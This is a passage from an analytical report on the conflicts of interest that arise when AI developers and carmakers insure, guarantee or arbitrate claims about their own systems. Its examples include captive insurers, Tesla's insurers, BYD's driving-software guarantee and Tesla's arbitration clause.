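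Laurenzo's data could show that something had changed, but only Anthropic could trace the decline to particular updates. Anthropic also chose the compensation, a reset of every subscriber's usage limits. Customers did not have to prove anything, but someone who had lost a week's work got the same reset as someone who had noticed no problem.

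## Insurance companies owned by AI developers

A developer that expects claims too large to settle with a refund usually wants insurance, and it can own the insurer. A captive insurer covers the developer against claims from other people, and mainly affects whether there is enough money to pay them. An affiliated insurer sells policies to the developer's customers, as Tesla's insurance companies do. Besides affecting the money available for claims, it replaces an independent insurer that might have pursued a claim against the developer.

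### How a captive works

A chatbot developer that can't buy enough liability insurance may set up a captive, an insurance company that it owns. The captive first needs a licence, which many companies get in Vermont, Bermuda or the Cayman Islands. The regulator reviews the captive's business plan, its capital and an actuary's forecast of its losses. The rules are usually lighter than those for ordinary insurers because the captive's only policyholder is its owner.

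In this invented example, the developer then puts $50 million of capital into the captive and pays it a first-year premium of $20 million. In return, the captive covers up to $200 million of any claim against the developer. It will pay the first $40 million itself, and it spends $8 million on reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, to cover the next $160 million.

| Size of claim | Captive pays | Reinsurers pay | Developer pays directly |
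|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $30 million | $0 | $0 |
| $120 million | $40 million | $80 million | $0 |
| $500 million | $40 million | $160 million | $300 million |

After buying reinsurance, the captive has $62 million. A $120 million claim would use $40 million of that, leaving $22 million, and a second such claim in the same year would leave the captive $18 million short. The developer would then have to add money or let the captive fail. Briefly's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* mentions this risk and adds that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives to cover liabilities such as cyberattacks and social media.

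A family that sues over a chatbot sues the developer and may never hear of its captive insurer. The developer reports the claim to the captive, which typically hires lawyers or a claims administrator. The captive's board, whose members often work for the developer, approves any settlement, although the reinsurers may have to agree to a large one. The developer's staff therefore largely decide what to offer, much as they would without a captive.

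An ordinary liability insurer also has a conflict of interest, since it saves money when claimants get less. But before selling a policy, it can ask how the developer's chatbot responds to suicidal users, and charge more or refuse coverage depending on the answer. A captive insurer, which the developer owns, has little reason to refuse its owner. Reinsurers may ask the same questions, so a developer that buys a lot of reinsurance keeps some of this outside scrutiny.

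The conflict matters less when the developer is also the claimant. Naik (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*, describes captives that insure data centres against physical risks. If a flood destroys the servers, the developer is in effect claiming from itself, and few outsiders other than its lenders depend on the captive's decision.

### Insurers' exclusions for AI

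Developers are considering captives because other insurers are wary of AI. Most business policies predate generative AI and don't mention it, so insurers and their customers generally assume that the policies cover it. That may change as policies come up for renewal. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, so these figures do not show how many businesses have lost cover.

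Insurers are understandably cautious about AI because they set prices from past losses, and AI has a short history. One faulty model could also cause losses for thousands of customers at once, whereas house fires mostly happen independently. According to CSIS, the most basic problem is that insurers can't see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the promised safeguards exist.

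Some insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool and insures the tool's performance, and Beazley asks customers how they govern their AI before covering them. But according to CSIS, these specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Exclusions also affect who investigates. If a company's AI agent deletes a client's records and an ordinary insurer pays for the loss, that insurer may be able to recover the money from the agent's developer, so it has a reason to find out what the agent did. An insurer that excludes AI losses pays nothing, so it lacks that reason to investigate. The company is then left to pursue the developer on its own, often under a contract that limits what the developer owes.

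An exclusion can create a need for the developer's records. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) points out that it may be hard to prove whether AI played a part in a cyberattack. If a policy covers cyberattacks but excludes AI, the insurer and its customer might both need a log from a developer that isn't a party to their dispute.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2025, Dey reported for Reuters on a Financial Times story about how OpenAI and Anthropic might pay for lawsuits. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive insurer and had up to $300 million of outside cover for emerging AI risks. Another source said the figure was much lower. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses from the lawsuits OpenAI faced.

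OpenAI does not appear to have announced a captive since then, but it has advertised for someone to study whether one is feasible, where to base it and how much capital it would need. According to the undated job posting, *Head of Insurance and Risk Management*, the person hired would also work in the treasury department, protect the company's balance sheet and "own the claims management framework".

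Metropolitan Life v. Glenn gave companies credit for separating claims handling from finances, but OpenAI's job posting combines them in one job. This is normal for a corporate insurance manager, who spends much of their time claiming money from the company's insurers. The arrangement would be a poor one if the same person also helped decide what OpenAI offered injured people.

Anthropic disclosed more about its insurance when it filed to go public in October 2026. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover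 the harm from a severe incident. Companies selling shares have good legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so the warning does not mean that Anthropic expects such an incident.

*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. The company has also promised to cover other parties' losses without a limit (uncapped indemnities). A captive could set money aside for these promises, but it would still be mostly Anthropic's money, and no captive of realistic size could pay for a catastrophe.

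Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Those people seem to include anyone injured by its products. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so it gives a claimant no right to a fair decision.

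*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that the leading AI companies share a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. The insurer would enforce safety standards, and members would review one another's incidents. Dattani co-founded a company that works in AI insurance and so has an interest in the subject, but the idea has an advantage over a captive owned by a single developer. If several developers have to pay for one developer's failure, its rivals have a reason to examine that failure closely, though they would still share its interest in paying claimants less.

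### Why an affiliated insurer won't sue the maker

An affiliated insurer covers the driver, and a driver who crashes may have a claim against the company that owns the insurer. The conflict is clearest in subrogation, when an insurer that has paid its customer tries to recover the money from the party responsible, which may be the insurer's owner.

Suppose an insurer pays $39,000 after a crash in which the driving software may have been at fault. The insurer has a 40% chance of recovering the full amount from the carmaker, and pursuing the case costs $8,000 whether it wins or loses.

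| Average effect of pursuing the maker | Independent insurer | Maker and its insurer together |
|---|---|---|
| Money the insurer recovers | +$15,600 | +$15,600 |
| Money the maker pays | Not its concern | −$15,600 |
| Cost of the case | −$8,000 | −$8,000 |
| Total | **+$7,600** | **−$8,000** |

The independent insurer gains $7,600 on average by pursuing a claim against the carmaker. If the carmaker owns the insurer, any money recovered only moves between two parts of the same group, and pursuing the claim leaves the group $8,000 poorer. The group would lose even more if the carmaker also paid lawyers to defend itself, or if the evidence helped other claimants. Its managers would not need to be dishonest to drop the case, since pursuing it would lose the group money.

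The customer might not notice any difference, because they receive the same $39,000. But no court examines the software, so other drivers and the regulator may take longer to learn about any defect.

The difference affects only larger claims. At these odds and costs, a case would be worthwhile for an independent insurer only if it had paid more than $20,000 on the claim, so it would not pursue the maker over a $6,000 repair either. It could lower that threshold by hiring one expert to examine many similar crashes.

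A 40% chance is also optimistic for some claims. In many US states, when a defective product damages only itself, its owner can't sue for negligence and has to rely on the warranty or contract. The owner's insurer generally gets no better rights than the owner. The maker is more exposed to liability when its software damages someone else's property or injures a person.

A second insurer is often also involved. If a Tesla insured by Tesla hits a Ford with an ordinary policy, the Ford's insurer can still bring claims against both the Tesla driver and Tesla. There is no second insurer when a car hits a tree, or when both cars have policies from the same maker. In September 2026, New York regulators rejected an application from Tesla's insurer because it wanted to cover only Teslas, according to Beinsure's *Tesla Insurance blocked in New York over Tesla-only auto coverage* (2026). The conflict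 of interest over crashes does not seem to have been the reason.

### California's action against Tesla's insurers

On October 3, 2025, California's insurance regulator began enforcement actions against two Tesla insurance companies and State National, an outside insurer whose policies Tesla had sold. The California Department of Insurance (2025) accused them of delaying payment on valid claims, ignoring customers' questions, investigating claims inadequately and denying them without proper justification. It said it had been warning them since 2022.

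Columbia Gorge News reported that the department had received 2,460 complaints over that time and that its investigators found 2,568 violations of state rules. California requires insurers to acknowledge a claim within 15 days and to accept or deny it within 40 days of receiving proof of the loss. According to SlashGear's *CA Is Taking Action Against Two Tesla Companies*, the department found delays for both Tesla's own customers and people who had collided with Tesla drivers.

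Most of the allegations are about delays, which may have nothing to do with who owns the insurer. The most relevant allegation is that the companies failed to investigate thoroughly, fairly and objectively in more than 150 cases. An insurer might investigate this way to protect its parent company, but it might also do so because it has too few staff. In its summary, the department does not mention vehicle data or accuse the insurers of shielding Tesla from blame.

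In *Tesla insurance hit by California regulatory action*, Araullo describes State National as Tesla's former underwriter in California, so a company outside the Tesla group had issued some of the policies in question. Tesla's ownership of an insurer can't by itself explain poor service on those policies.

The companies had 15 days to respond, and an administrative law judge could hold a hearing on whether they could keep doing business in the state. They also faced penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, or $10,000 if wilful, according to Insurance Journal's *California Department of Insurance Taking Actions Against Tesla Over Claims Handling* (2025). For 2,568 violations, the maximum would be $12.8 million, or $25.7 million if all were wilful. The department does not appear to have announced an outcome on its accusations by December 2026.

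Policyholders have also sued in Los Angeles over delayed and poorly investigated claims. Daily Journal's *Regulators target Tesla Insurance amid class action over claims mishandling* predicted that the state's action would almost certainly help the plaintiffs. One advantage of a licensed insurer is that a regulator can collect thousands of complaints too small to bring to court one at a time.

### The Texas order

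Tesla Property & Casualty agreed to pay a $100,000 penalty in the Texas Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2026), dated July 29. Unlike the California complaints, the Texas findings include a total number of claims, so readers can judge how common the problem was.

The department reviewed 39,481 claims from July 2024 to November 2025. In about 10% of them, or roughly 3,900, Tesla accepted that it owed the money but paid late. Texas law requires interest on late payments, but Tesla had not paid it on about 75% of those claims, or roughly 3,000.

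An earlier examination covered a sample of 110 payments from Tesla's first 16 months in the Texas market. Tesla had paid 26 of them after the legal deadline of five business days, in one case taking 96 days. It had used unlicensed adjusters for five. The department also found that before its investigation, Tesla had no procedures for complying with the state's prompt-payment law.

Tesla later reviewed its claims back to August 2024 and paid $117,384.65 in overdue interest, or roughly $40 for each claim owed interest. It also told the department that it had introduced proper procedures in November 2025 and that complaints had begun to fall around the same time. The department accepted these steps and Tesla's being new to the state as mitigating circumstances.

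These findings concern delay, licensing and paperwork. The department did not find that Tesla misused vehicle data, blamed drivers for the software's mistakes or underpaid claims, except for the interest it owed. A deliberate scheme is also unlikely, because $117,000 is a trivial amount for Tesla. Together with the earlier violations in Ohio, the order is good evidence that Tesla ran its claims department badly, but weak evidence about the conflict of interest.

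The penalty was also small. Even if the whole $100,000 had been for late payment, it would come to about $25 per late claim, which gives an insurer little reason to hire more adjusters.

A regulator investigating the conflict of interest could ask Tesla's insurers how often they had tried to recover money from Tesla. It could also compare how often Tesla's insurers and independent ones blamed the driver for crashes in which driver assistance was on. Insurance regulators can generally inspect an insurer's claim files, so they could do this without waiting for a lawsuit. They would have less power over a manufacturer that paid losses under its own guarantee, with no insurer involved.

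### Preventing crashes and setting prices

An affiliated insurer can give the maker a stronger reason to prevent crashes than lawsuits do. Suppose a software change costing $1.5 million would prevent 50 crashes like the one in the subrogation example. If the maker's own insurer covers all 50 cars, the group saves $1.95 million and should make the change.

If independent insurers cover the cars instead and pursue the maker every time, the maker expects to pay them $780,000. Its own lawyers might cost another $8,000 per case, bringing the total to $1.18 million. On these figures alone, it would save money by leaving the software as it is, because an insurer pays for a covered crash whatever the cause, whereas the maker owes damages only when someone sues and wins.

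This advantage depends on how many of the maker's customers buy its insurance. In the example, the maker would have to insure about 42% of the cars before the change paid for itself. The advantage also shrinks if the insurer can quickly raise premiums to recover the cost of crashes. It is weakest for the worst injuries, because the insurer pays nothing beyond the policy's limit.

The maker's data can also make prices fairer. Traditional insurers rely heavily on facts such as a driver's age, address and past claims. In most states where it sells insurance, Tesla adjusts premiums using a score based on driving behaviour, such as hard braking and following too closely. A careful 20-year-old can benefit, and a driver who learns that tailgating raises premiums may stop.

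The customer has to trust the maker's measurements. Tesla's driver score has at times counted forward-collision warnings, which the car's own software issues, so a false warning could lower the score because of the maker's mistake. A maker can also offer cheap insurance for its driver-assistance system partly to promote it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a discount reflects fewer crashes or marketing.

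### Independent insurers that use the maker's data

An insurer can use an AI developer's data without being owned by the developer. In January 2026 the insurer Lemonade announced a policy for Tesla drivers that cut the price per mile by about half when Full Self-Driving was on. Tesla had agreed to give Lemonade vehicle data that it could use to distinguish the software's driving from the human's.

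Lemonade's discount is more credible evidence of safety than one from Tesla would be, because Lemonade will lose its own money if cars driven by the software crash more often than it expects. Lemonade could still be wrong about the risk, or willing to lose money for a while to attract customers. Unlike Tesla's insurer, it would have a financial reason to seek compensation from Tesla after an expensive crash.

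Whether it could do so with Tesla's data depends on the terms of their agreement, which the companies have not made public. A carmaker might let an insurer use its data to set prices but not to sue the carmaker. It could also end the agreement if the insurer became troublesome. An insurer that had built a product around the data would then have to weigh a $7,600 gain from one case against losing the whole business.

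Data sharing can also work against drivers. General Motors supplied driving data to companies that passed it on to insurers, and some drivers found out only when their premiums went up. The US Federal Trade Commission accused GM of collecting and selling the data without proper consent, and in January 2025 it announced a settlement that barred GM from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. The data included how often a customer braked hard, but this would not have helped the customer prove that a car's software was at fault.

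Driverless taxis are a better example of what an outside insurer can do with a developer's cooperation. In 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo published a study of liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. They found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than expected from human drivers over the same distance. Waymo's employees helped write the study, but Swiss Re supplied the comparison from its own records of human drivers' claims, which Waymo did not control.

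Claims are a useful measure because people outside the company make them. Claims can't show why a particular taxi crashed, and they exclude anyone who was hurt but never filed one. But an insurer that covers several makers' cars can compare claims across makers and notice if one maker's cars start crashing more often after a software update, even if that maker never shares its logs.

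## Manufacturer guarantees that replace insurance claims

Some Chinese carmakers now pay for crashes themselves if their driving software was in use. BYD began in July 2025 by promising to cover losses that its cars were legally responsible for during automated parking, as Stumpf reported in *BYD Will Cover The Repair Bill* (2025). Owners in China could contact BYD's after-sales service instead of their insurer, so a scraped bumper would not raise their premium.

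On May 28, 2026, BYD (2026) extended the guarantee to city navigation, which drives a route through city streets while a human supervises. The guarantee is free, lasts one year, and applies to new buyers and to owners who upgrade to the latest version of God's Eye, BYD's driving system. BYD pays for repairs, injuries and damage to other people's property, with no upper limit.

### How BYD handles a claim

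The first claim came a day after the launch. Gasgoo's *First Case of City Navigation Underwriting* reports that a driver named Chen was using city navigation in Shenzhen when her BYD Denza scraped the car in front. The software made no emergency manoeuvre, and Chen braked during the collision. By the next afternoon, BYD had agreed to pay her direct losses in full. She called the process "very smooth".

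Owners have to report a crash to both BYD and their insurer, but the insurer must not pay anything yet. The owner takes the car to an authorised dealership for a technical inspection, which typically takes 24 to 48 hours. If BYD decides the software was at fault, it pays, and the owner can withdraw the insurance claim. If BYD decides the driver was at fault, the insurer handles the claim as usual.

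BYD therefore examines the car and its data first. When the company accepts a claim, the insurer has no loss to recover and no reason to investigate the software.

### The conditions

Some of the conditions are easy to check. BYD can confirm from its own records that the driver had the required software version and had passed a test in its app. City navigation must also have been on. Adaptive cruise control, lane centring and highway navigation don't count, and a driver may switch between several of these features on one trip. BYD reads the car's log to determine which was running.

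The car must also be legally at fault. BYD has least control over this condition, because traffic police ordinarily decide fault from the scene, witnesses and video. A finding of fault does not mean that the software made a mistake. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), China's Supreme People's Court confirmed in a February 2026 guiding case that the driver remains responsible even when driver assistance is on.

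BYD then decides separately whether the software or the driver caused the crash. Gasgoo reports that BYD pays only when it attributes the accident to the driving system. BYD's launch announcement did not mention this condition and promised to cover "all resulting economic losses" from an at-fault accident during compliant use, so an owner who had read only the announcement could reasonably expect broader coverage.

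"Compliant use" is the vaguest condition. BYD's announcement refers to compliance with "regulations", while China Daily's *BYD offers to cover losses from assisted-driving accidents* (2026) refers to "system rules". User manuals require constant supervision, so under the second wording BYD could use the log to argue that a driver who glanced at a phone had broken the system's rules, even if the police found no traffic offence.

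Read strictly, the last two conditions could defeat most claims. If the software steered slowly into a parked van, BYD could say that a driver who was watching should have braked, and that a driver who wasn't watching was not using the software compliantly. BYD did not make either argument against Chen, who braked only during the collision, but its announcement doesn't rule them out.

### XPeng and Yinwang

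XPeng, another Chinese carmaker, launched a paid service in April 2025, priced at 239 yuan ($33) a year according to Caixin's *Chinese Carmakers Roll Out Self-Driving Car Insurance as Drivers Fret Over Liability* (2025). Yinwang, a Huawei affiliate that supplies driving software to several car brands, includes a similar benefit in its premium software package and expanded it in June 2026. The car blogger 车市小喇叭, who prefers BYD's approach, describes Yinwang's new limits in *辅助驾驶进入“责任竞争”阶段，兜底机制需要看清细节和责任主体* (2026).

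| | BYD city navigation | XPeng | Yinwang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Free | 239 yuan a year | Included in a package costing 15,000 yuan after subsidies |
| Length | One year | One year, renewable | Three years, previously one |
| Limit | None | 1 million yuan | 100,000 yuan for damage to the car, previously 50,000 |
| Functions | City navigation | Navigation-assisted driving and parking | Parking, city and highway driving |
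| Who pays first | BYD | Usually the owner's insurer | The owner's insurer |

XPeng's service looks like insurance, but XPeng pays the claims. Customers can buy it only within 72 hours of one of XPeng's partner insurers issuing them a policy, 薛 reported in *穿过“人机共驾”定责迷宫 “智驾险”离真保险还有多远* (2025) for the newspaper China Securities Journal. Someone who had helped plan such schemes told 薛 that the ordinary insurer usually covers the basic loss and the carmaker covers the rest.

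Yinwang's customers must call the police to establish fault and then claim on their own insurance. Yinwang pays, up to its limits, only for losses beyond what that insurance covers. This arrangement is less generous than BYD's promise and may leave the owner with a higher premium, but an independent insurer has to look at the crash and pay for most of it, so it still has a reason to ask whether the software was at fault.

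### When the software hands back control

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h towards a stationary van. The software asks the driver to take over and switches off 33 metres from the van, which is two seconds away at that speed. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard. From the moment the software switches off, the car needs about 45 metres to stop, so it hits the van at about 46 km/h.

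The software was off at the moment of impact, but it had driven the car to where an alert driver could not stop in time. XPeng's service would still apply because it continues for five seconds after the software switches off.

BYD's announcement mentions no such period. BYD should pay if it considers what caused the crash, but it could refuse if it considers only whether city navigation was on at impact. Chen's claim doesn't settle which test applies because the software was still driving when the cars touched. If she had braked half a second earlier and switched it off, a rule requiring it to be on at impact would have penalised her for trying to avoid the crash.

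XPeng's five-second limit largely solves this problem in town, where a car at 60 km/h covers 83 metres in that time. It works less well at 120 km/h on a wet motorway. If the software hands back control 150 metres from an obstacle, a driver who does nothing hits it after 4.5 seconds, within the limit. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes as hard as the wet road allows hits it at about 63 km/h, after 5.4 seconds. Read literally, the rule would cover only the driver who did nothing. A fairer test would be whether an alert driver had enough time to avoid the crash, though that would give the carmaker more to decide.

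Under either rule, someone has to establish when the software asked for help, when it switched off, and what the sensors had detected by then. A dashcam might show when the car hit the van, but the other times are in the carmaker's log.

### Player and referee

Several people in the industry told 薛, for the July 2026 article *旧车险难兜新智驾 智驾兜底从“权益单”到“保单”待破局*, that carmakers offering these guarantees act as both player and referee. They hold all the driving data and use it to decide who was responsible, while customers struggle to obtain evidence. Kang Leishan, a legal scholar quoted in the article, wants an independent referee, with a third party writing the report on each crash.

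The criticism is fair, but an owner whose claim BYD refuses is usually no worse off than if BYD had promised nothing. Chinese law already holds the driver responsible, and the owner's insurance still applies.

That safety net also makes a wrong refusal less likely to be discovered. According to figures from PICC, a large Chinese insurer, cited by Gasgoo, the average loss in a driver-assistance crash was 47,000 yuan in 2025, 35% more than in other crashes. Suppose BYD wrongly blames the driver for a crash of that size, and the insurer pays for everything. BYD saves 47,000 yuan. The owner may only have to pay a higher premium, perhaps 1,500 yuan more, which is hardly worth a dispute over software logs. The insurer has more reason to dispute the refusal, but it would need BYD's data to win.

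An uncapped guarantee is most valuable to the owner and the victim after a serious injury, when the loss may exceed the driver's insurance. That is also when BYD has the most to gain by refusing to pay. It had little reason to refuse payment for a Denza scraped the day after the launch, because the repair was cheap, the owner was posting about it online, and a quick payment was good advertising.

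As of December 2026, the press appears not to have reported any refusal of a BYD claim or any lawsuit over one. This is mildly reassuring, but the city guarantee was only six months old, and owners whose insurers paid had little reason to complain publicly. Gasgoo writes that other carmakers with similar schemes often avoid responsibility by saying that fault is hard to define, but it names no cases. If BYD published how many claims it had received and refused, outsiders could at least see whether Chen's experience was typical.

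An insurance regulator may not be able to demand those figures. Guo Jinlong, an insurance researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told 薛 in 2025 that only licensed insurers may sell insurance, and that some of these schemes seem to get around the rules. Tesla's insurers had to answer to officials in California and Texas, who counted their late payments. A carmaker that pays under its own guarantee may face no comparable inspection, and no insurance rule requires it to set money aside for a guarantee with no payment limit.

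### What drivers gain

The guarantee is better than ordinary insurance for a driver whose claim BYD accepts. Chen got a decision in less than a day, and BYD promises a claim won't affect the next year's premium. The guarantee also addresses an unfairness in the law, which holds the driver responsible for mistakes by the carmaker's software.

BYD also pays for its own errors without anyone having to sue, so it has a direct financial reason to fix them. This incentive is weaker than Tesla's, because Tesla's insurers pay for covered crashes whatever the cause. BYD pays only when it blames its software, so it can reduce its costs by preventing crashes or by blaming more of them on drivers.

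The guarantees also persuade people to use the software. BYD says that use of automated parking rose from 21% to 93% after it introduced the parking guarantee (newmobility.news, *BYD pays out if its ADAS systems fail*). BYD announced the guarantee together with a major update to the parking software, which may explain some of the increase.

Greater use is good if the software parks better than people do, but it also means that drivers are relying on BYD's promise. A driver who lets the software park only because BYD has promised to pay has a legitimate grievance if BYD refuses. The same is true of city navigation, where a mistake can injure someone and drivers may be less attentive if they think BYD will cover any crash.

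BYD also chose which functions to cover. Gasgoo's *Who Dares to Provide a "Safety Backstop" for Basic L2 Functions?* argues that the guarantees neglect the simpler functions that most people use. Between January and April 2026, basic driver assistance was standard on 43.2% of new cars in China, while city navigation was standard on only 7.3%. The article describes a nighttime highway crash in which a car hit a parked lorry, killing three people, 40 seconds after the driver switched on basic driver assistance. BYD's city guarantee would not cover a crash like that. An uncapped guarantee is also cheaper to offer for city streets, where cars travel more slowly.

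### Regulated insurance and Mercedes-Benz

Chinese insurers had no policy for individual drivers that specifically covered driving software in July 2026, according to the leading companies 薛 asked, though they sold some product liability cover to carmakers. Insurers have too little experience to set prices, and each software update can change the risk. They also lack data, because the carmakers hold the sensor readings and the records of when drivers took over. The person who had helped plan such schemes told 薛 in 2025 that insurers made almost no money from them and took part mainly to get the carmakers' data.

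Beijing has begun to develop regulated insurance for cars at every level of automation. 经济参考报's *从“缺位”到“补位” 智驾险助力夯实智驾底座* (2026) identifies two main obstacles. The law still places responsibility on the driver, so a policy that covers software errors might be hard to apply after a crash. The industry also has no common rules for storing, retrieving and authenticating driving data. Ji Lihui, who manages a self-driving project at the carmaker BAIC, suggested running trials for two or three years to work out standards before changing the law.

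A regulated policy would bring back a separate company with its own money at stake and a supervisor to hear complaints. Chen Hui, an actuarial researcher quoted in the article, expects insurers and self-driving companies to develop shared interests, since both gain from fewer accidents. That should help with safety, but the policy alone would not give the insurer independent evidence. Like Lemonade, the insurer would depend for its data on a company it might have to accuse.

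Mercedes-Benz and Audi have made a comparable promise for Level 3 systems, according to newmobility.news. These systems drive the car in limited conditions, and the driver may look away until alerted to take over. BYD's chairman, Wang Chuanfu, described his company's guarantee as taking on that kind of responsibility early, while its software still needs supervision.

Drivers must supervise BYD's system, so the company is offering to pay for crashes that are legally the driver's fault. That makes its promise bolder than a Level 3 carmaker's, but also easier to escape, because BYD can examine its own data and conclude that the driver should have been watching. A Level 3 carmaker can't reasonably blame a driver for looking away before the system asked for help.

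## Warranty disputes and private arbitration

BYD's guarantee covers harm a car causes on the road. Almost every new car also comes with a warranty, in which the maker agrees to repair defects in the car itself for a fixed time or distance. Tesla's basic US warranty lasts four years or 50,000 miles, whichever comes first. Like most warranties, it excludes damage from misuse, accidents and ordinary wear, so someone has to decide why a part failed to determine who pays for the repair.

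With most car brands, the technician who examines a broken part works for an independent dealer. The manufacturer pays the dealer for warranty repairs, so the dealer saves nothing by blaming the owner. Tesla sells directly to customers and runs its own service centres, so its technicians work for the company that chose the part and would pay to replace it.

### Why warranties exclude misuse

A warranty can be evidence of quality. Suppose one carmaker's suspension fails in 2% of cars during the warranty, a rival's fails in 10%, and each repair costs $3,000. The warranty costs the better maker $60 per car and the worse one $300, so only the better maker can offer it cheaply. But if the worse maker rejects four out of five claims by wrongly blaming drivers, its warranty also costs $60 per car, and buyers can no longer use the warranty to judge quality.

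*Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985) considers products whose performance depends on both the maker's workmanship and the owner's care, when neither side can observe the other's effort. If a car's warranty covered every repair, the owner would have less reason to avoid potholes, but without a warranty the maker would have less reason to use stronger parts. The best available contract splits the loss, so each side has some reason to take care, though less than it should have.

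Excluding misuse from the warranty seems better, because each side would then pay for its own failings, but it works only if the cause of a fault is diagnosed honestly and accurately. A driver who hit a kerb has a reason to deny it, and the manufacturer has just as much reason to suspect it.

### Broken suspensions and disputed odometers

In December 2023, Reuters published *Tesla blamed drivers for failures of parts it long knew were defective*, based on thousands of company documents. It reported that Tesla's engineers had known for years that some suspension and steering parts failed too often, while the company told some owners they had damaged the parts themselves. One owner in England, Shreyansh Jain, lost steering control when the suspension of his new Model Y collapsed a day after delivery. Tesla attributed the collapse to earlier damage and declined to pay for repairs costing about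 $14,000.

Tesla called the article misleading and said it had paid for the vast majority of the repairs under warranty. Norway's road regulator later closed its own inquiry into Tesla suspensions after finding no serious risk. Both points count in Tesla's favour, but neither shows that Tesla was right to refuse the other owners' claims. A part can fail early without being dangerous enough for a recall, and those owners had no access to the failure rates in Tesla's files.

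In a 2025 lawsuit, Nyree Hinton, who had bought a used Tesla Model Y in California, alleged that its odometer overstated his mileage by at least 15%. He said this ended his warranty early and left him with a $10,000 suspension bill. Tesla denied the allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the odometer was wrong.

If an odometer overstated mileage by 15%, a 50,000-mile warranty would end after about 43,500 real miles. Hinton's theory that Tesla's software adjusted the reading would be hard to prove without the code. But any owner can easily check the reading against a phone's GPS over a long drive, so if the fault were widespread, many owners could document it without Tesla's help.

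### Paying for Full Self-Driving

Some Tesla owners say they never received the self-driving capability they bought. From October 2016, Tesla's website stated that its new cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) records that Thomas LoSavio paid $8,000 in early 2017 for two software packages, including Full Self-Driving. The software still requires a driver to supervise it. Tesla has denied misleading customers, and its promotional material suggested that full self-driving would have to wait for testing and regulatory approval. LoSavio produced evidence that Tesla had not applied for the approval it would need in California.

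Marc Dobin, a lawyer in Washington state, got back the $10,000 plus tax that he and his wife paid Tesla for Full Self-Driving on a 2021 Model Y. They had hoped it would keep her independent as her mobility declined. Tesla refused to activate it until their driving earned a high enough "safety score", a condition the contract did not mention.

Dobin took Tesla to arbitration. According to Electrek's *Tesla was forced to reimburse Full Self-Driving in arbitration*, Tesla sent two lawyers and one witness, a technician who had not reviewed the car's driving logs or checked what equipment it had. On June 30, 2025, the arbitrator ordered Tesla to pay $10,600 plus $7,975 in arbitration fees. The Deep Dive reports that Tesla has paid.

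Dobin pointed out that he won because of the undisclosed score. The award did not establish that every owner still waiting for a self-driving car deserves a refund. It required almost no technical evidence because the contract and the missing feature were enough. An owner who claimed that the software had steered into a kerb would have needed the logs that Tesla's witness had not read.

Ben Gawiser, who had paid the same price in Texas, went to small claims court. When he asked for a refund, Tesla offered only a service visit to check the system. Electrek's *This Tesla owner won $10k in court for Tesla's FSD lies* reports that he spent $72.88 on filing and postage and won $10,672.88 in April 2026 after Tesla failed to respond. Tesla then asked for more time, saying it had not received notice of the hearing. Because Tesla did not appear, the judgment is little evidence of how strong its defence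 might have been. But that month Elon Musk acknowledged that cars with Gawiser's generation of computer could not drive themselves without new hardware.

### Tesla's arbitration clause, step by step

Dobin went to arbitration because Tesla's standard order agreement requires it for most disputes. A customer must first send Tesla a written notice describing the problem and the remedy they want. If the dispute is not settled within 60 days, the customer can start a case with the American Arbitration Association, a private organisation that administers such disputes. A single arbitrator then hears the case instead of a judge or jury. If the claim is small enough, the customer can take it to a small claims court instead.

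A tentative ruling in Ventura County Superior Court's *Saeed Arjomand Bigdeli vs Tesla, Inc* (2026) quotes much of the clause, which covers disputes over any aspect of the customer's relationship with Tesla, including earlier claims over Tesla's statements about its products. Customers pay a filing fee, which the judge put at $225, and get it back if they win. Tesla pays the association's other fees, but customers ordinarily pay for their own lawyers and experts. Jalopnik's *Arbitrations Forged Against Tesla Begin To Prosper* attributes Tesla's payment of Dobin's fees to his victory, but under the wording in the Ventura case, Tesla would have owed most of them even if he had lost.

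Customers can opt out of Tesla's arbitration clause by sending the company a letter within 30 days of signing, but most people don't know this, according to Chemello's *Tesla's Safety Lawsuits Never Reach Courts Because Of The Fine Print* (2026). The purchase takes about ten taps on a screen, and according to MATR's *Bought a Tesla?* (2026), buyers accept the terms by placing the order, whether or not they open the link to them.

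The Ventura judge was inclined to enforce the clause anyway. Bigdeli had sued over problems with his car and did not oppose Tesla's request for arbitration. Tesla supplied no screenshots of what he saw before ordering, but the judge inferred that he had consented because he ordered the car and took delivery. She considered the contract take-it-or-leave-it but only mildly unfair, because the clause had a bold title, a box around it and a clear way to opt out.

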